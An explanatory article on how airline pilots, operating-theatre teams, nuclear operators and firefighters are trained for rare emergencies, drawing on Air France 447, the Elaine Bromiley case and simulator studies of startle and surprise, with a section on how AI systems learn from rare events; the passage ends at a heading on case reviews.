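# How Human Professionals Are Prepared for Rare Emergencies, and What Carries Over to AI

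## Why rare emergencies need special preparation

A rare emergency is a dangerous event that most practitioners never face at work but must handle correctly the first time if they do. Examples include an engine fire just after take-off, a patient under anaesthetic whom nobody can get oxygen into, a burst coolant pipe at a nuclear plant, and a floor that gives way beneath a firefighter. Airline pilots, operating-theatre teams, reactor operators and firefighters all spend working time preparing for such events. Over several decades, their employers and regulators have developed methods for this, including simulators, checklists, accident reports and regular tests. People who build AI systems face a version of the same problem, because a self-driving car or a software agent will sooner or later encounter a dangerous situation that was rare or absent in its training.

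### One career and a million flights

A failure that most pilots never experience can still happen several times a year at a large airline. Suppose that a failure occurs once in every 100,000 flights (an illustrative figure) and that a pilot makes 18,000 flights in a career, or about 600 a year for thirty years. The chance of completing all 18,000 flights without the failure is 0.99999 to the power of 18,000, or about 84%, which leaves a roughly 16% chance of ever experiencing it. An airline with a million flights a year should expect about ten such failures annually, and the chance of a year with none is about 1 in 22,000.

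This calculation treats every flight as equally risky and independent of the last. In reality, old aircraft and bad weather concentrate the risk in some flights, but no plausible correction for this would close such a large gap.

People usually learn a skill by doing it badly, seeing what happened, and doing it better next time. But a pilot has only about a 1.4% chance of meeting the failure more than once in a career, and a mistake the first time could harm passengers. So personal experience can't teach the response, and a long career is poor evidence that someone would cope.

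With two pilots in each cockpit, the airline's ten events a year teach about twenty people what the failure looked like and what worked. An airline of that size would need about 3,300 pilots at 600 flights each, and the rest have to learn from those twenty through reports, case reviews and stories. Psychologists call learning from events that happened to other people vicarious learning.

If there are twenty unrelated kinds of failure, each occurring once in 100,000 flights, a pilot's chance of meeting at least one rises to 97%, while the chance of meeting any particular one stays at 16%. A pilot should therefore expect something to go badly wrong at some point, but cannot know what it will be. Engineers use the term "long tail" for the very many kinds of situation that are individually rare but not rare when taken together.

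### From other people's accidents to a practised response

Knowing that something happened to a colleague doesn't make a person able to handle it. A person in a real emergency may feel startle, the fast bodily reaction to a sudden, intense or threatening stimulus. They may also feel surprise, the mismatch between what they expected and what is happening. They have to make sense of that mismatch before they can act well, which usually means changing their frame, the picture of the situation through which they select and interpret information. Some emergencies allow very little time for this.

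So each profession turns its record of past events into things a person can rehearse. Crews learn the most urgent actions as memory items, emergency actions that they must do from memory before opening any checklist. The rest are in written procedures. Some of these are symptom-based, which means that the crew picks the procedure by what the instruments show, without first diagnosing the cause. Crews then practise in simulators. This practice is meant to produce transfer, the use of something learned in training in a different, real situation, but it can also become negative training, which teaches a response that is wrong in the real event. Because people lose skills they don't use (skill decay), licensed professionals must also do recurrent training, periodic practice and testing that continues throughout their careers. The amount of recurrent training and who enforces it differ a good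 deal between professions.

### Airline pilots

Of the four professions, pilots sit formal tests most often. Under the UK Civil Aviation Authority's *ORO.FC.230 Recurrent training and checking* (2024), every airline pilot must pass a proficiency check on the type of aircraft they fly, and the pass normally lasts six months. The pilot takes the check as a member of a normal crew, so the examiner sees two people dividing the work. Pilots who fly on instruments must do it with no view outside until they reach the height at which they decide whether to land. An earlier wording from the UK Civil Aviation Authority spelled out the content: normal, abnormal and emergency procedures. An American captain needs a proficiency check in the aircraft type within the past twelve months, as LegalFix's *§ 121.441* reproduces the rule, and also, in the copy at CustomsMobile, further flight training within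 the past six, for which another check can stand in. (Many large American airlines train under a separate programme that the regulator approves, with intervals of its own.) Nearly all of this happens in a full-flight simulator, a replica cockpit on moving legs with a projected view outside, where an instructor can fail an engine at the worst moment and then reset the runway and do it again. The examiner is a senior pilot, often from the same airline, whom the regulator has authorised. A separate American rule, eCFR's *§ 121.439 Pilot qualification*, looks back only 90 days and asks for recent take-offs and landings. It keeps a pilot's hand in for ordinary flying and does nothing for engine fires. (The eCFR is the US government's continuously updated online edition of federal regulations.)

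### Operating theatres and delivery rooms

Emergency training is less uniform for hospital teams than for pilots. Anaesthetists, surgeons, nurses and midwives rehearse events such as a cardiac arrest during surgery, a severe allergic reaction, a baby whose shoulders get stuck during birth, or heavy bleeding after birth. They work on a computer-driven mannequin with a pulse and breath sounds while an instructor changes the readings on the patient monitor. Some teams go to a simulation centre. Others run the drill in their own theatre or delivery room with whoever is on shift, which also reveals problems such as a drug cupboard that nobody has the key to. How often teams train depends on the hospital and the country. Resuscitation certificates commonly last two years. In 2021 the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, began to require maternity units to drill severe bleeding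 and dangerously high blood pressure at least once a year. In England, a scheme run by NHS Resolution, the body that covers hospitals against negligence claims, has rewarded hospitals that get 90% of each maternity staff group through yearly emergency training. In both cases, outside checks mostly cover whether the drill took place and who attended. Unlike pilots, anaesthetists don't normally have to pass an examination in a simulator every six months to keep practising.

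### Nuclear control rooms

Reactor operators in the United States have the most detailed syllabus on paper. A licence covers one named plant, and under eCFR's *Subpart F—Licenses* its holder must complete a requalification programme of at most 24 months and then begin the next. Each programme includes a comprehensive written examination, and there is an operating test every year. The standard practice list has 27 items. Operators practise twelve of them every year, of which six are routine manoeuvres such as starting the reactor and six are losses of something the plant needs, such as coolant, electrical power or feedwater for the steam generators. They practise the other fifteen, which include control rods that will not move and a break in the main steam line, every two years. Operators can practise the emergencies in a plant-referenced simulator, which eCFR's *Part 55—Operators' Licenses*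 defines as one that models their own plant's control-room systems, including the consoles, and works with that plant's procedures. The operating test combines a walk through the plant with, in most cases, a simulator session, according to FindLaw's *§ 10.55.45 Operating tests*. American simulator requirements of this kind date from a rule that took effect in May 1987, according to the Federal Register (1994). Operators must also work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts a quarter. Anyone who works fewer must complete 40 hours under supervision before taking the controls again.

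A plant doesn't have to follow the list. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) may instead approve a programme built by a "systems approach to training", in which the plant analyses the job, derives learning objectives from it, designs the training around them, tests the trainees, and revises the programme based on how they then perform at work. That seems sensible, because twenty-seven items are a lot to practise but cover few of the ways a reactor can go wrong.

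The plant generally sets and marks the tests, and a regional NRC examiner collects the results. Every second year the NRC also plans a one-week site visit by at least two examiners or inspectors. At plants under the newer Part 53 rules, an operator who fails the two-yearly examination comes off duty until they pass a retake (eCFR). The law firm Morgan Lewis reports that the NRC has approved revisions to its inspection programme that cut safety-inspection resources by about 38%. In September 2026 the agency also proposed more flexibility in licensing control-room staff, which it has not yet adopted. The proposal is part of a wider overhaul summarised in *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026).

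### Firefighters

Firefighters are an unusual case because they do go to fires, but most never face a collapsing floor or a colleague lost in the smoke and running out of air. Recruits train in live burns, inside concrete or steel buildings that instructors can set alight repeatedly, and in blacked-out mazes that they crawl through in breathing apparatus. Serving crews return to both, and practise calling a mayday and dragging out a downed colleague. The American federal workplace rule on fire brigades has long called for training at least once a year for every member and at least once a quarter for those who fight fires inside buildings. However, it does not cover city and county fire departments in states without a federally approved safety plan of their own. Training there depends on state certification, voluntary national standards and the department's own training officer. Most American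 firefighters are volunteers, so much of the practice has to fit into evenings and weekends.

### How an AI system acquires a skill

Nearly all current AI systems are neural networks, in which a very large set of numbers, called parameters, determines the output for a given input. A training program sets these numbers automatically. It gives the network an example, such as a camera image from a car paired with the right steering angle, measures how far the network's output is from the right answer, and shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller. It then moves on to the next example, repeating the process millions or billions of times. Language models, which are trained on large amounts of text to continue and answer text and can now often use tools, start out the same way. Each example is a stretch of writing, and the right answer is the text that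 comes next.

For many tasks, nobody can supply the right answer at every step, so developers use reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. The system acts in a simulation, a rule scores the result, and the training program adjusts the system's parameters to make high-scoring actions more likely. A simulated car can crash ten thousand times overnight without hurting anyone. Engineers may write the simulator by hand or use a world model, an AI model that generates how an environment would look and respond to actions.

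A model's parameters normally stay fixed after training. A self-driving car that narrowly avoids a crash will drive exactly as it did before, unless engineers collect the recording and train the system again. A language model can use text it receives during a task, such as an incident report, but this doesn't change its parameters. Training a model further on a smaller, chosen set of material is called fine-tuning. A known risk of fine-tuning is catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses an old ability when it learns something new.

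The airline calculation also applies to training data. In a million random examples from normal operation, a one-in-100,000 event appears about ten times. A system that gets all ten wrong and everything else right is 99.999% accurate. Ordinary training reduces the average error, and ten examples have very little effect on an average over a million. Developers can correct for this by repeating the rare examples, giving them extra weight or simulating more of them, but only for events that somebody has thought of. Even rarer situations may have no examples at all. For those, designers usually provide a fallback, such as stopping, pulling over or calling a human, which the system uses when it judges that it cannot continue normally. The fallback works only if that judgement is right, and the judgement is probably least reliable in unfamiliar situations.

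Self-driving cars can share experience of rare events more directly than pilots can. Every car in a fleet can run on the same parameters, so the developer can train on all ten events from a million trips and then update every car. An airline can't copy twenty pilots' experience into the other 3,300, so it has to rely on reports, procedures, drills and tests. Those methods were developed around people, who can get frightened and forget things, but can also learn a good deal from a single story. A developer can give an AI system the same accident reports and checklists and put it through the same simulated failures, but some of these methods may not work on a machine.

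## Startle and surprise in real emergencies

Pilots tend to use "startle" to mean surprise as well, but the difference matters for training. A moment to settle is mostly what a frightened person needs if they understand the situation, but it won't correct a calm person's misunderstanding of what is happening.

### How each reaction does its harm

A startle begins 10 to 20 milliseconds after a bang, a flash or a lurch, before the person can judge whether it matters. They blink, their face and neck tighten, and they stop what they were doing and look for the source. The arousal fades if the source proves harmless, but if it looks dangerous, stress hormones keep the heart rate and breathing up, and the person finds it harder to hold on to a plan or ignore whatever is loudest or brightest. *Managing Startle and Surprise in the Cockpit* (Landman, 2019), a doctoral thesis from Delft University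 of Technology, cites older experiments by Thackray in which a startling stimulus disrupted pilots' performance on a tracking task for at least 30 seconds.

Surprise is slower than startle and depends on the pilot's frame, which is their understanding of the situation. As long as the frame fits, an experienced pilot doesn't have to read each instrument afresh or work out every next step. When a reading contradicts the frame, the pilot can dismiss the reading as a mistake, add a detail to the frame to account for it, or discard the frame and find another. People avoid the last option for as long as they can, probably because it takes the most work. Until they find a new frame, they react to one alarm at a time, because they can't tell which alarms belong together.

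Startle and surprise can each occur alone. A lightning strike can startle a pilot who expected lightning, and an autopilot that quietly does something odd can surprise a pilot without frightening them. The combination is worst because replacing a frame takes working memory and deliberate attention, which stress reduces. According to Landman, stressed people also have trouble seeing how separate pieces of information relate, and they prefer simple, familiar solutions to ones that need analysis. So a startled pilot who needs a new frame is likely to pick whichever comes to mind most easily.

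### Air France 447

The Air France 447 accident did more than any other to bring startle into pilot training, and it lasted less than four and a half minutes. The Airbus A330 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on the evening of 31 May 2009 with 228 people on board. *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French accident investigation authority, the BEA, reconstructs the flight's last minutes from the flight recorders. Shortly after 02:00 (all times are UTC), the captain left the cockpit to rest and two co-pilots took over, with the less experienced one flying.

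At 02:10:05 ice crystals blocked the pitot probes, the small forward-facing tubes through which an aircraft measures its airspeed. The speed readings became inconsistent, so the autopilot disconnected. The flight controls also switched to a mode called alternate law, which lacks the normal automatic protection against a stall. A wing stalls, losing much of its lift, when its angle to the oncoming air, called the angle of attack, is too steep. Pilots recover by lowering the nose. The aircraft was level at about 35,000 feet with both engines running normally, and the crew had lost little besides reliable speed readings. Under the procedure for unreliable airspeed, pilots set a pitch and a power that they know will give a safe speed, and wait.

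The pilot flying took the controls, corrected a roll with large sideways movements of the stick, and pulled the nose up. A stall warning sounded briefly. About ten seconds after the disconnection, the other co-pilot correctly said that they had lost the speeds, but neither called for the procedure. The aircraft was soon climbing at up to 7,000 feet a minute. The other co-pilot told his colleague to watch his speed and go back down. The pilot flying agreed and eased the nose lower, but not enough to stop the climb. About half a minute after the failure, the left speed display was working again.

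At 02:10:51 the stall warning started again and sounded continuously for 54 seconds. The pilot flying applied full thrust and kept pulling back. The aircraft reached about 38,000 feet and began to fall. The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, and his two colleagues told him they had lost control and didn't understand why. Around then the warning stopped, although the stall was getting deeper, because the measured airspeed had fallen so low that the computers rejected it as invalid.

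At 02:12, the aircraft was falling at around 10,000 feet a minute, with its nose well above the horizon and an angle of attack of more than 40 degrees. The pilot flying said he had the impression of a crazily high speed, and he briefly extended the airbrakes. Lowering the nose was the right action, but when he did so for a moment, the speed readings became valid and the stall warning came back. The warning stopped when he raised the nose again.

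**02:13 and 02:14.** As the aircraft passed 10,000 feet, both co-pilots were moving their sticks at the same time. None of the three pilots had identified the stall by the time the recording ended at 02:14:28, and nobody survived the crash.

The summary slides for BEA's *Final Report* (2012) list the crew's failure to link the missing airspeed to its procedure among the steps that led to the accident. The written procedure existed, so this was a failure of recognition. Landman suggests that the crew adopted the wrong frame, that they were flying too fast. Pilots hear a lot about the danger of flying too fast at high altitude, and this crew had little training in high-altitude stalls, so that explanation came to mind more easily. It would explain the shaking, the airbrakes and the raised nose, but not why three trained people did not mention a stall warning for almost a minute. For that, Landman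 points to the signs of extreme stress in the cockpit.

### The death of Elaine Bromiley

The next emergency involved no loud noise. On 29 March 2005 Elaine Bromiley, aged 37, went into a private clinic in England for a routine sinus operation. After anaesthetising her, the anaesthetist could not fit a laryngeal mask, a device that sits over the entrance to the windpipe and keeps the airway open. *Independent Review on the Care Given to Mrs Elaine Bromiley* (Harmer, 2005) describes what followed. Ventilating her proved almost impossible, and her blood oxygen saturation, normally well above 90%, fell to 40%. A second consultant anaesthetist and the ear, nose and throat surgeon came to help, but they could not see her larynx to pass a tube through it. Anaesthetists call this "can't intubate, can't ventilate", and they had guidelines for it. The last resort is to open the airway surgically through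 the front of the neck, which the surgeon in the room could have done.

The doctors kept trying to intubate. Nurses recognised the emergency but could not make themselves heard. Bromiley never regained consciousness and died thirteen days later. Her husband Martin, an airline pilot, had expected an automatic investigation like those that follow air accidents, and was stunned to learn there would be none. The clinic commissioned Harmer's review at Martin's request, on terms that ruled out assigning blame. The Independent's *When surgery goes wrong* reports that the review found no shortage of knowledge, equipment or staff.

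This is usually called fixation. The doctors saw the problem roughly as "a difficult intubation", and seen that way, another attempt is always reasonable. Anaesthetists intubate patients every working day, but most of them never cut into a neck. To switch, the doctors would have had to accept that the technique they were good at was not going to work. Each failed attempt was evidence for switching, but it also left the patient short of oxygen for longer and raised the doctors' stress, which would have made switching harder. The point about stress is an inference, because nobody measured it. The nurses may have seen the emergency sooner partly because they weren't holding the instruments.

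### The same stall, expected and unexpected

Researchers can measure the effect of surprise in a simulator by running the same emergency with and without warning, which they can't do with a real accident. For *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots* (2017), Landman, Groen and colleagues put 20 working airline pilots through the same stall twice, once announced and once not. The pilots averaged about 7,000 flying hours. They had just been briefed on the recovery procedure and had practised recovering from eight upsets, including four stalls, repeating the last one until they got it right.

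Before the announced stall, the experimenters told the pilots that something would stall the aircraft as they crossed a landmark. Before the unannounced stall, they falsely told the pilots that the stall exercises were over and that the next part concerned illusions of motion. They asked each pilot to climb at a landmark and notice how the pitch felt. Just before the landmark, they asked the pilot to rate any sickness on a scale placed down by the throttles, so that the pilot looked away. Then a sudden tailwind cut the airspeed by 75 knots in five seconds. Half the pilots had the unannounced stall first and half had it second.

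The experimenters checked the simulator's recordings against four parts of the recovery procedure:

| What the pilot should do | Did it when expecting the stall | Did it when surprised |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnect the automatic throttle first | 11 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Begin by pushing the nose down | 16 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Push enough, for long enough, to avoid a second stall warning | 10 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
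| Use the pitch trim to help | 9 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

Fourteen of the twenty pilots met fewer criteria when surprised, and none met more. The average time to the first control input rose from 2.0 to 4.1 seconds, though some of the increase must be the time it took to look up from the sickness scale. The most worrying drop is in pushing the nose down, because that is what ends a stall.

The pilots rated their surprise at 8.4 out of 10 in the unannounced stall and 1.4 in the announced one. Their anxiety ratings were similar (4.1 and 3.3, a difference that could be chance), and their heart rates rose by about 14 beats a minute both times. So they performed much worse in the unannounced stall without being clearly more stressed, which fits the idea that the wrong frame made their performance worse. One pilot said he had a different "mental image" of the task and had to switch.

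All twenty pilots still recovered the aircraft safely, and surprise increased their average altitude loss by less than 200 feet. Many missed parts of the procedure even when they expected the stall. Landman and colleagues concede that they couldn't train anyone to full proficiency, so pilots who had mastered the recovery might have been less affected by surprise.

An earlier study of stall models for airline training, by Schroeder and colleagues at the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), provides weaker evidence for the same conclusion. According to Landman, the experimenters led pilots to expect some other event and then stalled the aircraft on final approach with a tailwind. Seventy-eight percent of the pilots made errors in a recovery they had performed many times before. But the experiment had no announced stall for comparison, so we don't know how many would have made errors even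 if they had expected the stall.

### Startle on its own

The most recent of these experiments seems at first to contradict the rest. In *Relationships Between Pilots' Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance*, Chen, Landman and colleagues (2026) had 26 professional pilots fly eight short scenarios in a simulated light twin-engined aircraft. Two were uneventful. The others included an engine failure, a lightning strike, a main display going black, and heavy cargo sliding to the tail with a loud scrape. Around each event, the pilots also heard digits through their headsets and had to click a button once for odd and twice for even. The researchers used the speed of the clicks to measure the pilots' spare mental capacity. Afterwards, the pilots rated their startle and surprise from 1 to 5.

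Each additional point of startle was associated with clicks that were 49 milliseconds slower, after adjusting for differences between pilots and between scenarios. For surprise, the difference was 2 milliseconds, which is indistinguishable from zero. Neither startle nor surprise affected how many answers the pilots got right.

Surprise may still be harmful. The click task measures how fast someone handles a simple extra job, whereas the stall experiment measured whether pilots did the right things to the aircraft. A pilot can sort odd numbers from even ones at full speed while being completely wrong about why the nose is rising. Chen and colleagues also suspect that their surprising events were too easy to make sense of. A black screen is odd, but a pilot recognizes it at once. The more surprising scenarios did tend to produce slower clicks, but this is weak evidence because there were only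 eight scenarios and they differed in many other ways.

Being startled had a smaller effect than having something difficult to do. The engine failure slowed the clicks by 257 milliseconds compared with a normal take-off, after allowing for how startled and surprised the pilots were, while going from the bottom to the top of the startle scale accounted for about 200 milliseconds. The lightning strike was the most startling event but had only a brief effect, presumably because the pilots didn't have to do anything about it. More experienced pilots slowed down less. Laboratory results are also mixed. Chen and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Schwartz and colleagues in which startled people did no worse on a mental task, and slightly better when the task was hard. People in a laboratory know that the noise can't hurt them, so it's difficult to say which result is closer to what happens in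 a real cockpit.

Startle can delay an action that the pilot already knows they must take. In an experiment by Martin and colleagues that Landman summarises, pilots flew the same missed approach (breaking off a landing and climbing away) with and without a fire alarm and an explosion. With the alarm and explosion, a third of them started the manoeuvre late, even though what they had to do was the same.

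### Finding startle after the fact

The BEA concluded that "the startle effect played a major role in the destabilisation of the flight path" of Air France 447, in a passage quoted by Landman. That conclusion is hard to verify, because flight and voice recorders capture control movements and speech but don't measure fear. If investigators infer startle from clumsy flying and then use startle to explain the clumsy flying, their reasoning is circular. They also start from accidents, so they miss crews who were startled but then flew the procedure correctly. Landman and colleagues cite a survey of Dutch pilots which found that automation surprises are quite common in ordinary flying and usually have no serious consequences.

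The abrupt stick movements in the first seconds after Air France 447's autopilot disconnected look like a startled person's, though even Landman says only "perhaps". But a startle reflex is over in moments, and the disruption Thackray measured lasted roughly half a minute, while the crew held the nose up for most of four minutes. Prolonged stress may have played a part, but an explanation also has to account for what the crew believed was happening.

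Landman makes a broader version of this criticism. She reviews several accidents and finds that the trouble often begins when crews underestimate or disbelieve the problem, and that panic comes later, if at all. In August 2005 the crew of West Caribbean Airways 708 were flying too high for the thrust their engines could produce with the anti-icing on. They didn't notice the aircraft losing speed, and it stalled. The captain apparently took the loss of power for an engine flameout and pulled the nose up, and he disregarded his first officer, who told him twice that they were stalling. The crew asked air traffic control for a lower altitude but did not declare an emergency. They seem to have misunderstood the problem rather than been startled by it.

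Her account is open to some of the same suspicion, since anyone who knows that an aircraft stalled can label every mistaken action "wrong frame". But the stall experiment supports it, because the experimenters changed the frame and the pilots flew worse. Nobody has produced equally direct evidence that startle alone makes trained pilots lose control. Regulators nonetheless tend to write "startle and surprise" as a single phrase, and some of the techniques that airlines have adopted deal mainly with startle.

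### Techniques for the first minute

Airlines already had decision routines for emergencies, such as FOR-DEC and DODAR, but these begin with diagnosing the problem, which a startled and surprised pilot can't yet do. The newer techniques are meant to be used before these routines. One is Breathe-Analyse-Decide (BAD). Another came out of a project for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) by the Dutch aerospace laboratory NLR, with KLM. It was first called Unload-Roll-Power, after the actions for recovering an aircraft from an upset, but applied to the pilot. It later became Reset-Observe-Confirm. Pilots rated it 8.3 out of 10 on average and called out more observations when they used it. But Landman, van Middelaar and colleagues (2020) point out in *The Effectiveness of a Mnemonic-Type Startle and Surprise Management Procedure for Pilots* that the project couldn't show whether pilots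 made better decisions, because it had asked them to concentrate on performing the technique properly.

They tested a technique of their own on that question. Its four steps spell COOL:

- **Calm down.** Breathe deeply, sit upright, relax the shoulders and hands.
- **Observe.** Read out pitch, speed, bank, altitude and rate of climb, and say what the aircraft is doing, before trying to explain it.
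- **Outline.** Say what the problem seems to be.
- **Lead.** State a plan and carry it out.

Twelve airline pilots learned COOL and practised it in five scenarios. Another twelve flew the same scenarios without it. All 24 then flew four new emergencies alone in a simulated light twin: flaps that extended on only one side, cargo sliding to the tail at take-off, a false stall warning, and an airspeed reading that drifted steadily lower. The experimenters scored each flight on a list of sensible actions that didn't require knowing the exact cause.

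The pilots with COOL met 59.6% of the criteria for decisions, and the comparison group met 34.4%. For example, the pilots with COOL more often left extra room for the final approach or climbed higher before trying the flaps. One pilot in the comparison group selected full flaps after the cargo shift and lost control of the aircraft. The comparison group did better on immediate handling, scoring 77.5% to the COOL group's 54.6%. COOL made no difference to diagnosis. Both groups identified half of the faults, and none of the 24 pilots worked out that the cargo had moved.

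The technique helped pilots in the minutes after an upset but made them perform worse in the seconds during it. Part of the reason is that some pilots started the technique too early. When the cargo shift threw the nose up, five of the eight pilots with usable audio recordings began the Observe step before they had recovered. One breathed deeply and read out that the pitch was passing 30 degrees and that he could hear a stall warning, while the aircraft was stalling. The experimenters had told them all that flying the aircraft came first, and they had all agreed. Starting early can't fully explain the result, though, because the COOL group also more often let the aircraft roll too far in the flap emergency, where the two pilots with usable recordings had not started reading out instruments early. Perhaps just having a procedure in mind distracted them.

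Landman and colleagues suggest adding "fly" as an explicit first step. That would probably help a little, but pilots who had just agreed to the rule still broke it, so they likely need separate practice in recognising the right moment. The pilots found the procedure too elaborate to use when truly startled. Several wanted to drop the last two steps, call out what a reading meant ("speed is low") instead of the number, or leave the observing to the second pilot in a two-person crew. In a 2016 University of North Dakota dissertation on brief startle training, Gillen suggests returning the aircraft to a steady state with known settings while observing. For Air France 447, that would have been close to the correct procedure.

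Almost every pilot in that experiment used COOL when an emergency came, and about 90% completed all four steps. They had a note of the steps on the control column and had been told to apply them to anything unusual. Using a routine was far less common in training at an airline, Luxair, which taught its pilots a simpler one in an eight-minute video. The pilot turns their head to the side window, looks slowly back across the instruments to the other pilot, and only then evaluates the situation. This takes less than ten seconds and is meant to prevent a hasty reaction. Landman counted how many pilots used the routine when they then flew an emergency in their recurrent training. Nine of the 38 Boeing 737 pilots did, in a scenario where a bomb went off on board, as did four of the 18 Q400 turboprop pilots, who lost one engine and then the other.

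Of the Boeing pilots who skipped the method, 37% said they forgot, another 37% said it didn't suit the situation, and the rest said they had their own way of dealing with startle. More than half of the Q400 pilots thought it didn't apply. Many objected to looking out of the side window, which they found senseless, a waste of time or even disorienting. The airline had left little time to explain the reasons for it. The test may also have been weak, because nearly half of the Boeing pilots had heard about the scenario from colleagues, and several Q400 pilots said theirs wasn't startling enough. One said the method might be more useful in cruise, when a crew isn't already expecting a failure.

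Landman concludes that a technique which only calms people down doesn't resolve the surprise. If the pilot still can't explain what the aircraft is doing, the stress will soon come back. She has more hope for training in which pilots must work out for themselves what has gone wrong, which requires simulator sessions they can't predict.

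## Choosing what to train for and learning from other people's accidents

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, set out model training programmes in its *Manual of Evidence-based Training* (2013). They give each airline pilot 48 hours in a simulator over three years. Tests take up part of that time, and in the rest pilots can practise only a few of the things that could go wrong.

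For decades, regulators decided what crews had to train for mostly by adding events to a list after bad accidents, and they rarely took anything off. According to ICAO, the crashes of early jets still shaped the list long after the aircraft had changed, and the programmes became so full that training turned into box-ticking. Meanwhile, aircraft had become so reliable that many accidents involved aircraft that were working properly, for example when a crew lost track of their position and flew into a hillside.

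### Ranking the dangers

In 2007 the airlines' trade association, IATA, brought together regulators, manufacturers, airlines and pilots' unions to rethink the list. Experienced pilots scored every threat and error they could name, for each phase of flight, on three five-point scales:

| What the pilots scored | Lowest level (1) | Highest level (5) |
|---|---|---|
| How often a pilot will have to deal with it | Once in a career or less | More than once a year |
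| The most likely outcome if the pilot has had no training for it | Insignificant | Significant damage or deaths |
| How much training helps | It doesn't reduce the severity | It is essential to understanding and coping |

The analysts multiplied the three scores and kept every item whose product was above the median, as long as its training score was at least 3, meaning that training helped at least moderately. From the remaining items, they kept those above the median on likelihood times severity. Finally, they added any item still left with a training score of 4 or 5.

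That last step matters most for rare emergencies. Suppose an event happens once in a career at most (1), would probably kill people if the pilot were untrained (5), and responds well to training (4). Multiplying the three ratings gives 20. A nuisance that happens several times a year (5), slightly reduces the safety margin (2) and responds only a little to training (2) also scores 20. On likelihood times severity alone, the nuisance would score 10 and the rare event 5, so without the last step the nuisance could be kept while the deadly event was dropped.

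The scores are crude because multiplying them treats ranks as quantities. An event that happens every year is about thirty times as frequent as one that happens once in a thirty-year career, but its likelihood score is only four times as high. The bottom level also groups a failure that one pilot in six will meet with one that only one in a thousand will meet.

Scoring severity as if the pilot were untrained is a good idea, though. AVweb's *IATA Reports Lower Accident Rate, Higher Fatalities In 2025* notes that airlines had no accidents from loss of control in flight that year, although it has historically been among the main causes of fatal crashes. Someone who ranked dangers by that year's accidents would cut stall-recovery practice, even though that practice may be part of the reason there were no such accidents.

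The group checked the pilots' opinions against observers' notes from about 10,000 flights, recorder data from more than 3 million, and over 3,000 American accidents and incidents from 1962 to 2010. Each source has gaps. Software that scans flight recorders finds only the events it has been programmed to detect. Accident records depend on governments finishing their investigations, and governments had published fewer than half of the final reports due since 2018, according to Phelps in *IATA Identifies Three Safety Areas For Attention*. Halldale's *IATA Safety Report Reveals Training Priorities for Aviation Industry* puts the completion rate at 75% in North Asia and 20% in Africa, so anything specific to flying in Africa is probably under-represented.

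### Training for events that nobody listed

The list will never be complete, however good the ranking. ICAO addresses this with evidence-based training, which uses the listed events to practise general abilities. The premise is that a pilot who has mastered a limited number of these abilities should be able to manage a situation that nobody foresaw. IATA's *Data Report for Evidence-Based Training Amendment (2021)* (2021) lists nine such competencies, including communication, manual control of the flight path, workload management, and problem solving and decision making.

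A training module starts with a realistic flight in which the instructor looks for each pilot's weak points. The crew then practises demanding manoeuvres and spends most of the remaining time on scenarios that run in real time. Instructors grade how the pilots worked as well as how the flight ended. If an approach goes badly, they look for the reason before asking the crew to repeat it.

To save time, ICAO also lets airlines group malfunctions by what the crew has to do: act urgently, follow a complicated procedure, fly with damaged controls, fly with missing or unreliable instruments, or manage the consequences for a long time. A pilot who copes with one malfunction in a group gets credit for the others. This assumes that much of the skill carries over from one malfunction to another. A blank display and a false airspeed reading would both count as instrument failures, but the false reading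 is much harder to spot.

IATA's update compared the original priorities with data from 2010 to 2020 and found that they largely held up. It recommended practising windshear (a sudden change in the wind) more often on the newest jets. It also proposed making "surprise" a principle for designing every session instead of a separate training topic, which fits the evidence that pilots do worse when they don't know what is coming. The European Commission adopted rules for a basic version of the training in December 2020. American airlines have mostly kept their own Advanced Qualification Program. Halldale's *Clearing the Confusion About AQP, CBTA, & EBT* explains that this program trains and tests the narrower skills within each flying task.

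IATA believes pilots trained this way are more competent and confident, but it is hard to show that they crash less. AVweb reports a five-year average of one fatal accident per 5.6 million flights, or about seven a year worldwide, so no airline has enough accidents to compare its record before and after the change. The case for evidence-based training therefore rests mainly on instructors' grades and on the argument that the old lists couldn't work.

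### From one crash to a new syllabus

On 12 February 2009, the crew of Colgan Air 3407, a turboprop approaching Buffalo, New York, let the plane slow down too much. The captain's control column began to shake to warn of a stall. He pulled it back when he should have pushed it forward, and the plane crashed, killing all 49 people on board and one on the ground.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but cannot make rules, published its report a year later. The airline had trained its pilots to recover at the first warning of a stall, and the pilots knew the stall was coming. The NTSB recommended that pilots also practise full stalls that they don't expect. In August 2010, after a campaign by the victims' families, Congress ordered the FAA to require stall training. The FAA issued its rule in November 2013 and gave airlines until March 2019 to comply,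 partly because existing simulators couldn't reproduce a full stall realistically. The training took ten years to reach every American airline pilot, even with a thorough investigation, public pressure and an act of Congress.

### Reports from people who got away with it

Accident investigations don't cover the many flights that come close to crashing but land safely. In December 1974, a TWA crew approaching Washington misunderstood a clearance, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots never heard about the incident.

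The Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began in 1976, passes on such warnings. The FAA pays for it, but NASA runs it, because pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. A pilot, controller or mechanic describes what happened in their own words. Analysts with aviation experience read the report, sometimes phone the person who wrote it, and then remove the names. They send urgent hazards to whoever can fix them, publish a monthly bulletin, and put many of the accounts in a public database, which developers can also use as a source of text for AI systems. Someone who files within ten days of an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty, unless the event was a crime or an accident.

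People have sent in more than two million reports. The system is good at revealing that a problem exists, but the number of reports on a subject can't show how often it happens, because pilots report when they are worried, want protection, or have just read about someone else's similar experience.

Firefighters have copied the idea. Fire Engineering's *SITUATIONAL AWARENESS* describes a confidential near-miss system run by the International Association of Fire Chiefs. The reasoning comes from Heinrich's accident pyramid, in which many unsafe acts lie beneath each serious injury, so reducing the unsafe acts should reduce the injuries. This works only if small and large accidents have the same causes. For example, a fire department could eliminate sprained ankles without making a floor collapse less likely.

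### Case reviews and stories

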